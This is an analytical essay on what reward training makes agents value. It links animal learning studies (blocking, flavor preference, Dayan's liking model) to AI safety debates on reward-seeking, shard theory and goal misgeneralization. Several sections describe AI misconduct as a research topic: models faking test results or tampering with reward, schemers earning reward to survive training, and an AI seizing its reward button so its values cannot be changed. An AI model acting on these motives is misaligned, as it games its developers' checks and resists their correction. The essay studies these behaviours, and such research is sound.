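Earlier learning about one cue can completely prevent learning about another. If the agent already gives the coin a value of 1 when the wall first appears, no error is left, so the wall gains no value. Psychologists call this blocking, and *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes it as one of the results the rule readily explains. Sosa and Treviño add that learning rates also change with experience, because animals pay more attention to cues that have predicted something important. A cue's small early advantage could therefore grow.

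The shared error also complicates extinction. Extinguishing one feature leaves the others unchanged, so if the agent meets the wall alone and gets no reward, the wall loses its 0.25 while the coin keeps its 0.75.

*A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment in which Rescorla rewarded two cues separately and then presented them together with the same reward. Because the cues' predictions add, the pair predicted twice what the animals got, and both cues lost value even though the reward had never stopped. A cue can also acquire a negative value if it regularly signals that an expected reward won't come. If a cue with a value of −1 is presented with a previously rewarded cue with a value of 1, their predictions sum to zero. The absence of reward then produces no error, so the previously rewarded cue keeps its full value through any number of unrewarded trials.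 An experimenter who had overlooked the negative cue could easily conclude that the preference for the other cue was intrinsic.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives each cue a single number, but according to *How common is a common error term?*, an animal's association can include the sensory qualities of the reward, its timing and its pleasantness. Explaining the devaluation experiments, in which spoiling sucrose put rats off almond but not banana, requires at least the sensory qualities, which the rule does not represent.

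### Liking as an advance on nutrition

Sugar's nutrients register later than its sweetness, so a rule that learned only from the nutrients would have to connect them with a choice made long before. Dayan simulates an agent that finds a morsel of food on 30% of trials and, nine steps after tasting it, receives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the starting situation rises slowly and unevenly.

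Designers of learning programs speed things up with shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards. This can go wrong. A simulated bicycle rider that earned extra reward for progress toward a goal, with no penalty for riding away again, learned to ride in small circles. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed potential-based shaping, which avoids the problem. The designer assigns each situation a number φ, the potential, as a rough guess at its long-run worth. The agent then receives the change in φ whenever it moves:

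δ = *r* + [φ(*s′*) − φ(*s*)] + *V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

The agent gains immediately when it moves to a more promising situation and loses the same amount when it moves back, so the gains and losses cancel out over a circular route. The hints affect how fast the agent learns, but once learning has finished, the total estimate, *V* + φ, still equals the real reward to come. Starting an ordinary temporal-difference learner with *V* equal to φ has the same effect.

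Dayan proposes that "liking" in animals works as such a potential. A sweet taste raises φ, which immediately gives the animal credit for choosing the food. When the food is digested, φ returns to zero, and the reward from the nutrients has to offset the drop. He compares liking to a loan that the later reward repays. In his account, "wanting" tracks the nutritive value that the gut eventually detects.

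If the taste predicts the nutrients accurately, the early reward it provides is later offset exactly, and the agent learns fast. Dayan also tried an imperfect predictor, in which φ faded before digestion was over and the nutrients arrived over five steps. The starting value then rose quickly, dipped between roughly the 200th and 400th trials, and recovered as learning carried the value of the nutritional reward back to the start.

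He then simulated three flavors, with a learning rate of 0.4:

| Flavor | Sweetness (φ) | Nutrients (*r*) | Learned value over repeated exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutritious but not sweet | 0 | 2 | Rises late, ends highest |
| Sweet without nutrients | 2 | 0 | Rises very fast, then returns to 0 |
| Moderately sweet and nutritious | 1 | 1 | Rises fast and stays at 1 |

A shortened calculation shows why the second flavor rises and falls. Suppose the animal sees the drink, tastes sweetness, and then finds that no nutrients follow, with one step between each event. On the first exposure, the sweetness produces an error of +2, which raises the value of the drink to 0.8. The end of the sweetness produces an error of −2, which lowers the value of having just tasted it to −0.8. This negative value subtracts from the drink's value on the next exposure. The drink's value peaks at 0.96 on the second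 exposure and falls to 0.08 by the tenth. With a longer delay before the missing nutrients, the peak is higher and comes later.

Dayan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had run this experiment, so the curves are predictions. They also depend on the animal continuing to drink. If it gave up the sweet drink while its estimate of the drink's value was still falling, that estimate would stay too high.

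### The simulated flavors and the real rats

The flavor that is nutritious but not sweet resembles the sour and bitter flavors in the stomach-tube experiments, which rats came to prefer without clearly enjoying them more. Dayan's account predicts this separation between preference and enjoyment. It fits the speed of learning less well, since some rats needed only two training sessions, perhaps because their guts detected the nutrient within minutes.

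Dayan's second flavor differs from almond mixed with saccharin, though both are sweet and have no calories. Dayan's flavor is sweet on every exposure, whereas almond isn't sweet itself and has only accompanied saccharin, and in the test the rat tastes it in plain water. The simulation models whether a rat tires of saccharin, while the flavor experiments measure how the rat responds to almond after the saccharin is removed.

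Extending the model to almond requires an extra assumption. If almond only predicts sweetness, its value should rise during the first pairings and then fall, even while saccharin is still present, as the rat learns that no nutrients follow. Fanselow and Birk gave their rats the saccharin mixture for three days, which may have been too short for any fall to appear. Once almond comes in plain water, its remaining value should decline like that of any other prediction.

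Alternatively, the pairing might have given almond its own potential, so that the rats now enjoy its taste, much as Harris and colleagues suggested. In Dayan's model, though, even a permanent liking doesn't support a permanent preference, because *V* gradually becomes negative enough to cancel φ. Dayan acknowledges that experience can change what an animal likes, most clearly when sickness follows a food, but argues that occasional changes of this kind don't change the final values.

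Either way, the preference should fade with enough unrewarded drinking, but in thirsty rats it lasted through 20 tests. The results of Dwyer and colleagues are also hard for the learning rules to explain. Their rats lost the sign of pleasure while still preferring the flavor, even though both flavors by then came with the same weak sugar solution. Dayan's model allows wanting without liking only when nutrients support it, and here the nutrients were equal. A stored policy would explain the persistence more easily than a value function.

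Thirst raises the separate question of what counts as reward. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory by Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin that Dayan discusses, the environment supplies food and water, and the body determines how rewarding they are. Each bodily variable, such as hydration, has an ideal level, and the reward for an action is how much closer it brings the body to that level. Water is therefore very rewarding to a dehydrated rat, but its reward is zero or negative for a rat that has drunk enough. Dayan goes further and suggests that evolution may have supplied only a potential, something like an estimate of expected lifetime, whose rises and falls serve as reward.

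On this view, reward never stopped for the thirsty rats. Almond water and plain water relieved thirst equally well, and a policy gradient leaves a preference unchanged when the rewards are equal. That would explain why their preference for almond lasted through 20 tests. It doesn't explain why the hungry rats' preference declined. Neither bottle fed them, so their rewards were equal too, and the policy gradient again predicts no systematic change. Explaining the difference between the groups requires something that neither rule contains, such as the separate associations with taste and with calories that Harris and colleagues proposed.

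## Should training produce love of the reward or of what comes with it?

The learning rules divide credit among the coin, the wall and whatever else an agent perceives. An agent usually doesn't perceive the reward signal, because the training program uses it only to adjust the agent's weights. AI safety researchers have long debated whether an agent could still come to want that signal above everything else.

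### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that very capable agents probably won't pursue reward for its own sake, although many researchers expected them to. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it earns a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. A person like this, for example, would rather have the brain signal that follows a bite of pizza than the pizza.

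In his example of what reward does, someone goes out for pizza with friends, and the first bite releases reward in the brain. The brain identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations, a process called credit assignment. The person may have been thinking that the friends would be fun to see and the pizza shop was nearby. Since those thoughts were about friends and pizza, the person becomes more inclined to seek out friends and pizza.

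Credit assignment could also strengthen a thought about reward, such as "pizza will set off my reward circuitry." Someone who often acted on that thought would gradually come to care about reward itself. But the thought has to be there first, and Turner sees no reason why reward would create it. Suppose an agent earns reward by putting trash away in a room with blue walls. Turner asks why we would expect it to start thinking about reward but not about keeping the walls blue.

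The order in which the agent learns things also matters. It learns to put trash away long before it understands that a button delivers its reward. Once it understands this, it can foresee that pressing the button would strengthen its tendency to press it, until it no longer cared about trash. If it wants the trash put away, it therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks people rarely try to stimulate their own reward systems directly (wireheading) for the same reason, because they have come to care about things like their dogs and don't want to stop caring about them.

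Textbook theorems guarantee that certain learning rules end up with the policy that earns the most reward, which seems to suggest that training produces love of the reward. Turner replies that the theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent can do. If they applied to people, everyone would eventually cross the world to take cocaine, provided it was rewarding enough.

Another objection is that training selects agents for earning reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly want other things. He adds that if an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for earning reward.

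He allows that capable agents may have weaker, secondary desires for reward. In 2023 he also limited the argument to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. He had already corrected the original essay's claim that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. Policy gradients make certain actions more likely in certain situations, by whatever change to the weights achieves this. So the step from "the agent was thinking about trash" to "the agent will value trash" is a plausible guess about neural networks, but the update rule doesn't guarantee it.

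The comparison with blue walls is weaker than it looks, because thinking about reward sometimes helps the agent earn more of it, for instance when a coding model faces a faulty test, while thinking about the color of the walls never does. Likewise, reward and red objects are equivalent only while the two coincide perfectly.

Turner's own footnotes contain some contrary evidence about people. He thinks most people, offered either pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without the pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were very hungry. This suggests that people want pizza at least partly for the pleasure. It doesn't show that they are reward optimizers, because pleasure may not be the signal that trains the brain, and Turner says he doesn't know how the two are related.

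### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope call their account of what training produces instead shard theory, and CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes it. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. When a friend's smile triggers someone's reward system, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such occasions, the person acquires something like a friendship shard, which affects their choices whenever friends are involved.

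*Shard theory is it true for humans* recounts another of their examples, a baby who likes juice. Grabbing the pouch leads to juice, so the baby learns to grab it. Later the baby learns to move around looking for the pouch, and eventually to keep track of where it might be. A simple reflex has grown into something that looks much more like a goal. In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Pope discussed whether advanced AI would similarly end up as a "mishmash of contextually activated desires" or would coherently maximize one thing.

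Shard theory gives Allport's functional autonomy a mechanism. His sailor went to sea for the wages, but by this account reward often strengthened his thoughts about ships and the sea while he was on board. The theory also explains why a person can have many conflicting values, since different situations activate different shards.

Shard theory doesn't settle whether a rat values almond, because a shard could be either a reflex to lick whenever almond touches the tongue or a liking for almond strong enough to make the rat learn to press a new lever. Delamater's rats turned away from a flavor after its nutrient had become sickening, which fits if their shard concerned the nutrient. González and de Brugada's long-trained rats ignored such a change, which fits if theirs concerned the flavor. To predict such results, the theory would have to specify which shard a given training schedule produces.

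Turner offers a partial answer in another footnote, suggesting that learning tends to follow concepts the learner already has. For example, someone who runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals. If he is right, what an agent comes to value depends a good deal on which concepts it already had when the rewards began.

Critics also object that shard theory gives genes too small a role in shaping human values. Pope and Turner deny that these values are a complicated set of inherited drives, but twin studies suggest that some of the variation in people's biases is heritable. This evidence isn't decisive, because genes could affect what a person finds rewarding, or how fast they learn from it, while the values themselves still come from experience.

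### Planners, and rules that train planners

Some agents are designed to pursue reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he knows of no real training method that produces a similar agent.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is a more practical example. Before each move, it simulates many continuations, favoring moves with a high estimated chance of winning and adding a bonus for those it has explored less. A win earns a reward of +1 and a loss −1, so AlphaGo searches for the reward in the ordinary sense.

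An agent that plans toward predicted reward doesn't necessarily want the reward signal itself. Rigoli's planning agent rates the chocolate bar a ten and the fridge a zero. Suppose it considers a plan to rewire itself so that every outcome registers as a ten. If it judges the plan by its present ratings, the plan scores badly because it yields no chocolate. If it instead uses the rating it predicts it will register after the rewiring, the plan scores very well. Both versions of the agent plan toward predicted reward, but only the second has a motive to tamper with the signal. AlphaGo can't consider such a plan, because it can only consider moves in Go.

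Even with his later restriction to learning rules without a model of the world, Turner's conclusion doesn't follow, because a simple rule can train a network that adapts and plans. Suppose only one of two levers gives a reward, and the reward occasionally moves to the other lever. A policy gradient can train a network with no memory to choose the left lever. If the reward moves to the right lever after training stops, the network keeps choosing left forever.

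Suppose the same rule trains a network that has a memory and can see its past rewards. Its weights no longer change after training, but when the levers' rewards swap, it tries the old lever a few times, gets nothing, and switches to the other. The network behaves as if it had a model of the levers, even though the training rule contains none.

So a frozen policy can still follow reward when the reward moves. Whether it does depends on training, because a network trained with levers that never swapped would not have needed the record of past rewards. A language model that writes a program, reads the test results and revises its work resembles the network with a memory. It uses the results to decide what to do next, but that alone doesn't show that it wants good results for their own sake.

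### Agents that already know about reward

Turner's point about timing depends on an agent forming its values before it knows what reward is. That is plausible for a rat or a child, and for the trash-collecting robot he had in mind. But a language model has been trained on a lot of text about reward, graders and AI training before reinforcement learning begins. It may already produce thoughts about reward, which training can then strengthen. Turner has since conceded this and now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He adds that a model might learn the stereotype that smart AIs chase reward, and then chase reward because it sees itself as a smart AI.

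Højmark and colleagues argue that training pushes models toward seeking reward because tracking the grader is a reliable way to earn reward under almost any reward function. They found that o3 responded more to its beliefs about the grader as training went on. However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find this effect in Olmo 3, an openly documented model.

An agent that understands its training might also pursue reward as a means to other goals. Turner's trash-collecting agent avoids the button because pressing it would change what the agent wants. But if it expects its developers to retrain agents with low scores, the same wish to protect its values gives it a reason to score as high as it can. Pope made the related point, in a footnote to Turner's essay, that an AI might take control of the button just to stop anyone from changing its values, which he would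 call seeking power rather than reward. Turner's argument offers little reassurance about how agents will behave, even if it is right about what they ultimately want.

### What reward hacking shows

By 2025, language models were often caught hacking their rewards, and many people took this as a refutation of Turner. He replied that they were confusing two kinds of behavior. A model that writes the expected test answers into its code has found an unintended way to satisfy the tests. A reward optimizer in his sense would value the number itself, and would rewrite the scoring program if it could. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step toward changing its own reward function, and the model almost never did.

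Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses four cases to distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking. In a boat-racing game, a well-known program earned reward by spinning in circles. This was reward hacking, but the program couldn't have been reward-seeking because it had no concept of a grader. A coding model that considered faking test results, and decided against it only because a grader would probably notice, would be reward-seeking without reward hacking. A model can also do both, or can solve the task without considering its score.

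Meinke's distinction supports Turner's reply, since hacking alone is weak evidence of motive. But Turner's original definition of a reward optimizer is a problem for him, because a model that fakes its test results seems to fit it by choosing reward without the finished task. He later set a stricter standard for a result that would prove him wrong. After ordinary training, the system would have to choose reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and it would have to try to influence the reward signal itself. This standard is clearer, but a model that cares a great deal about its score could fail to meet it because it never saw a way to tamper with the signal.

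Researchers also can't settle the matter by reading what a model writes as it reasons. Turner points out that a model that writes about getting higher reward may only mean doing well, or may be repeating a phrase it has read. It might also want reward as a means to something else.

### Which motives survive training

Turner asks what reward does to an agent's thoughts. The behavioral selection model, from the essay on how training selects motives, is about which thoughts will still be influential at the end of training. Its unit is the "cognitive pattern", a computation inside the AI that influences its actions, perhaps only in some situations. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. In *Thinking about LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) also proposes "cognitive pattern" as a basic term for describing language models.

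The model predicts that several very different motives can do equally well. A pattern that seeks reward does well, and so does one with a distant goal that requires surviving training, because it will seek reward as a means to that goal. The essay calls an AI with the second kind of pattern a schemer. A patchwork of narrow motives can do just as well if each one earns full reward in its own kind of task, which is roughly what shard theory predicts.

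How much training strengthens a motive can depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose a model wants a high number in the file where its developers record rewards. As long as the model can raise that number only by passing tests, training strengthens the motive. If the model learns to edit the file, and the training program doesn't read rewards from it, editing doesn't strengthen the motive further.

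Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of the motives that aim closely at selection. A model might instead want its current tendencies to keep their influence after release. Developers could tell the two apart by credibly offering a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, while the other model would refuse because it would expect developers who saw it accept to train that tendency away.

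When different motives are equally successful in training, other factors must determine which one a network learns. A single general motive may be simpler for a network to represent than hundreds of narrow ones. There are many possible schemers, since almost any distant goal can give a model a reason to seek reward, but a schemer needs extra reasoning each time to work out why reward serves its goal. These considerations favor different motives, and nobody knows how much weight each deserves.

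One of the essay's suggestions applies Mill's account of money to machine learning. During training, a schemer only needs to earn reward. The part of the network that connects reward to the distant goal doesn't help it do so, and may gradually disappear, leaving an agent that wants reward for its own sake. A policy gradient alone wouldn't remove this connection, because the connection doesn't affect reward. Removing it would also take weight decay or a penalty for the extra reasoning.

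### Counting traits

Several papers from late 2026 turn these arguments into equations. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let *z* measure some trait of a model's answers, and let *w* be the factor by which an update multiplies each answer's probability, with an average of 1. Then

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait also tend to gain probability.

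For example, suppose that half of a model's programs contain comments. Of these, 80% pass their tests, compared with 60% of the others, because the model comments its code when it is being careful. The reward depends only on the tests. If an update multiplies the probability of each passing program by 1.03 and each failing one by 0.93, the total probability of commented programs rises by 1% and that of uncommented ones falls by 1%, so the share with comments goes from 50% to 50.5%.

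If the same reweighting continues until only passing programs remain, the share with the comments reaches 57%. Every program then earns the same reward, so the share stays there. The comments have become more common without ever earning any reward, and nothing in the reward will reverse the increase.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* simulates a small policy in which reward depends on each action's hidden quality, and a trait merely correlates with that quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no action showed the trait, its frequency couldn't change, however strongly the trait would have correlated with reward.

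That last result is another form of Turner's main premise, that training can't strengthen thoughts about reward in a model that never has any. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* concludes that developers should pay attention to which motives a model tries out during training, since reward can only reinforce those.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a related calculation on a large scale. It uses how common each behavior is before reinforcement learning, and how much reward that behavior tends to earn, to predict how a language model will change. When the trait is reward itself, and training divides rewards by their standard deviation as GRPO does, the covariance between the trait and the scaled reward equals that standard deviation. Reward should therefore rise quickly while answers differ in quality and level off as they become alike. With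 one learning constant estimated from a single run, the report's predictions for 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

These equations apply to motives in the same way as to any other trait, whether it is a habit of reasoning about the grader or a habit of commenting code. To predict which motive will prevail, we need to know how often each appears and how much it helps.

### Why variety might favor reward-seeking

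*Physics of RL* is a mathematical model of that contest. On each task, an attempt either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. If *p* is the share that does, the average reward is

*p* × (reward when the model reasons about reward) + (1 − *p*) × (reward when it doesn't)

Training changes all three quantities. Reasoning about reward may help at first, but the model also learns tricks for each task, and once these work just as well, reasoning about reward gives no further advantage.

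A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the variety of tasks matters. Suppose reward-seeking starts in 1 in 10,000 attempts, and each batch of training multiplies its odds by 1.1 until the model has mastered the tricks specific to the task, which takes 20 batches per task. If all 100 batches use one task, only the first 20 raise the odds of reward-seeking, and it ends up in about 7 in 10,000 attempts. If the 100 batches are split evenly across five tasks, and reward-seeking carries over from one task to the next while the tricks don't, every batch raises its odds, and the same amount of training brings it to about 58% of attempts.

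In the full model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks are needed for it to win. This holds if reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the local skills do.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework on several training setups and models. The paper likewise predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

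The prediction applies to general strategies, and reward-seeking is only one of them. In the discussion of *Physics of RL*, a reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over from task to task. Careful reading and the intention to do what the user asked would carry over too. Another reader noted that reward-seeking might depend on task-specific skill, since a model that can't program gains little from knowing that the tests must pass. Varied training might therefore produce a model that is competent and does what users ask, as long as the graders reward that on nearly every task. If they often reward something else, a model that thinks about the grader has an advantage.

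### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx proposes that reward is evidence of value, whereas others in the dispute have assumed that an agent comes to value either the reward or something that accompanied it. On this view, the rat learns from the sweetness of almond water that the drink is good, much as a person learns from a thermometer that a room is warm. An agent that treats reward as evidence would have no reason to tamper with it, just as a person who wants a warm room has no reason to hold a match to the thermometer.

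The idea fits some of the flavor results. If the rat once took sweetness as evidence that almond was good, plain almond water adds no evidence in almond's favor but doesn't strongly contradict the old evidence, so the preference could last through 20 tests. But sickness after sugar suggests that sweetness was a misleading sign all along, so anything the rat valued because of it should lose value. This is roughly what happened to the flavors in the devaluation experiments.

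But the idea can explain the opposite results almost as easily. A rat that had come to expect sugar might count its absence as a bad experience, and the rat's preference would then fade, as it did in some hungry rats. The proposal can't be tested this way until it specifies how much each experience should count.

If reward is evidence of a deeper value, we also need to identify that value. For a rat, nutritional value is a fair candidate, since Dayan treats liking as an early estimate of it that later experience can correct. A language model has no obvious counterpart. Its reward might be evidence of what its developers want, but only an agent that already cared about what they want would use it that way.

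### From animals to machines

Turner's argument relies on the example of people, who learn from reward but mostly don't make it their main goal. How strongly this supports a prediction about AI depends on which natural process training resembles. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues against using evolution as the comparison. (The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun the values its developers gave it.) Evolution changes genes, and in most species what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Training changes the network that acts, so it looks more like an individual's learning than like natural selection.

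If Pope is right, human indifference to genetic fitness is weak evidence of what training will produce. Turner can still use evolution as he did, because a single counterexample refutes the claim that selecting for something always produces agents that want it. But people disagree about whether humans are a counterexample. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, lists one essay titled "Humans aren't fitness maximizers" and another titled "Evolution Solved Alignment".

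Learning within a lifetime is the better comparison, but a brain's built-in reward system never switches off. Someone who loves their dog enjoys its company every day, so their affection has never been tested without reward. Allport's banker still longed for the sea after he had left it, but he may have gone on enjoying his memories of it. A released language model usually keeps its preferences only because its weights are fixed. The human examples therefore can't show that a model would keep its values if training resumed with different rewards.

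Animals have many reward signals that change with their needs, while a coding model may get a single number, computed the same way every time. If the thirsty rats kept their preference because the rewards were equal, the same explanation could apply to a model. But if they kept it because taste and calories form separate associations, a model may have no equivalent.

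## Which features do simulated agents pursue, and do they stop when the reward changes?

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that ran right instead of collecting its coin. The researchers trained it on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earned 10 points and nothing else earned any. In all 100,000 computer-generated training levels, the coin lay against the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

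An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage may come from avoiding enemies. Armstrong and colleagues had an interest in a poor score for the ordinary agent, because they were presenting their own remedy. But Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found much the same. Their agents, trained in ten separate runs, earned almost as much when the coin was invisible. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin a little less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behavior.

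Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and doing it in more levels helped further. In another game, a mouse that had always found its cheese in the top right corner of a maze needed far more variety. It kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

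Including a few levels that separate the coin from the wall may not be enough to teach an agent the right goal, because training usually maximizes average reward. If only one level in 1,000 separates them, an agent that fails every such level loses about 0.1% of its reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained on ordinary random mixtures of levels still learned the wrong goal in simple grid worlds. Methods that select levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score were more robust, but they didn't always find the ideal policy.

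### Collecting keys and shields

Langosco and colleagues also built a game in which keys, like Mill's money, are useful only for what they can obtain. An agent in a maze collects keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. In the test the ratio was reversed. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of the keys it already held, which were displayed in a corner of the screen.

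Shah and colleagues found a milder version in a game with apples, monsters and shields. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses a point when it meets a monster, unless the agent has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Picking up a shield earns no points. Some agents trained on games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. When these agents played for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had experienced play without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

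The agents may have been following a routine of walking toward any visible key or shield. They may also have been acting on a prediction that keys lead to reward, which they could no longer correct because learning had stopped before the test.

An agent may keep doing what it learned in training even when it can observe that its rewards have fallen. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order and could learn the order by following a partner. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe its past rewards. Its partner had always been reliable in training, so the agent had little reason to learn from falling rewards, like a network trained with levers that never swap.

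### Color, shape and earlier training

In CoinRun, the agent could follow either an object or a direction. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent would follow color or shape. They trained it to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this preference for color in a smaller maze.

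In a larger and newer set of experiments, agents mostly favored shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond in mazes. Twelve trained on one goal, and 96 trained on one goal and then another. (Adding agents that trained with irrelevant objects in the maze brought the total to 298.) Each agent then faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, 100 times per pair. Its choices were largely consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties.

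Shape usually mattered more than color, depending on the shape. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects to diamonds. Brown and Young fitted a model that gives each feature a learning rate. The rate was 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and plus signs, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, which was also the color of the maze walls. A preference for color over one shape is therefore consistent with a preference for another shape over color. The rates depend on the network and on how the objects are drawn, so they may not apply to Langosco and colleagues' gem and line.

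The model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule. If one leaves out its terms for confusion between features, training on a goal changes the value of each of the goal's features by

(feature's rate ÷ sum of the goal's rates) × (target value − goal's present value)

Suppose the target is 1 and all features start at 0. Training on a red diamond gives red a value of 0.56 and the diamond shape 0.44. If the goal then changes to a red cross, red already supplies 0.56 of the target, so only 0.44 is left for red and the cross to share. The cross ends up at 0.29, compared with 0.66 in an agent trained only on the red cross. Red rises to 0.71, and the diamond shape stays at 0.44 because the new goal has no diamond in it.

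The real agents followed this pattern. Earlier training on a red diamond strengthened the later preference for red and left the agent with a much weaker preference for crosses. Old preferences also lasted when the two goals had nothing in common. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds to most others. The model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases when it used an agent's whole training history, compared with 77.3% when it used only the latest goal. Ignoring the order of the goals barely lowered overall accuracy, to 87.1%, although order could make a large difference when two goals shared a feature.

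Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one kind of network on one kind of task. The persistence they found is also less impressive than it sounds, because the second set of mazes in these experiments contained only the new goal, so the agent never reached a blue diamond that no longer earned a reward. Its preference survived a period without the cue, as the flavor preference of Kimbrough and Houpt's rats did during their 34-day break, but did not go through extinction.

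### Ending a distorted reward

In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds with one of seven distortions, which he named after psychological disorders. Six altered the reward, and the seventh made the agent discount later rewards more steeply. He then continued training from the most severely affected agents, with the distortion either kept or removed. Each figure in the table is an average over five training runs.

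| Distortion | What Prasad measured | Distortion kept | Distortion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for having few dangers in view ("mania") | Death rate | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Bonus for returning to a checkpoint ("checking") | Rate of checking | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Repeatable bonus on one tile ("addiction") | Share of time on the tile | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Cost for moving forward ("depression") | Share of actions that move forward | 0.00 | 0.20 |
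| Penalty for having a danger in view ("anxiety") | Choice of the valuable, risky goal | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Shock on the short route ("post-traumatic stress") | Use of the short route | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Steeper discounting ("impulsivity") | Choice of the larger, later reward | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The recklessness, checking and drug-seeking in the top three rows disappeared. In the other rows, where a low number is the symptom, the agents recovered little or not at all.

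The average of 0.20 for each kind of avoidance comes from an all-or-nothing result. Prasad gives a 95% interval of ±0.39 around each average, which is what five runs produce if one agent recovers completely and the other four don't recover at all. So most of the avoiding agents never used the feared route again, and five runs are weak evidence of what share would recover.

Prasad's explanation is that an agent that avoids a penalty never learns that the penalty has gone. In the anxiety experiment, the agent could reach a valuable goal through a corridor lined with lava, or an equally distant goal worth 0.15 times as much across open ground. An agent that always crosses the open ground keeps earning the small reward it expects and never tries the corridor, where one trip would earn it more than six times as much. The drug tile is different because an agent that stays on it after the bonus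 ends earns nothing, so any accidental visit to the goal is a clear improvement. Prasad's agents also received a small entropy bonus, which would encourage such accidents more easily when no reward was reinforcing the old behavior.

This explanation fits the depressed agents less well. An agent that never moves forward can't reach any goal, so its old behavior wasn't earning enough reward to explain why it continued. After the penalty ended, these agents moved forward in 20% of their actions, less than the third expected if they chose at random among the three available actions. They may have needed more time to find a reward by chance. The impulsivity result is also hard to interpret, because even agents with normal discounting from the start chose the smaller, nearer reward 46% of the time.

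To treat the avoidance, Prasad first offered a reward for reaching the feared route, but this failed because the agents never went there to collect it. He then penalized the safe route and gradually reduced the penalty to zero. Afterwards, in the original environment, the formerly anxious agents chose the risky goal 93% of the time, averaged over 15 runs, and the formerly traumatized ones used the short route 90% of the time, averaged over ten. The intervals around these averages match those expected if 14 of the 15 agents and nine of the ten had recovered completely.

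The agents kept using the route they had feared after the penalty on the safe route ended, so most of their avoidance had probably lasted because they lacked evidence about the feared route. Elizalde's rats, by contrast, returned to their old favorite flavor after two days with only the other flavor, but the other flavor came without starch too.

### Old experience and new rewards

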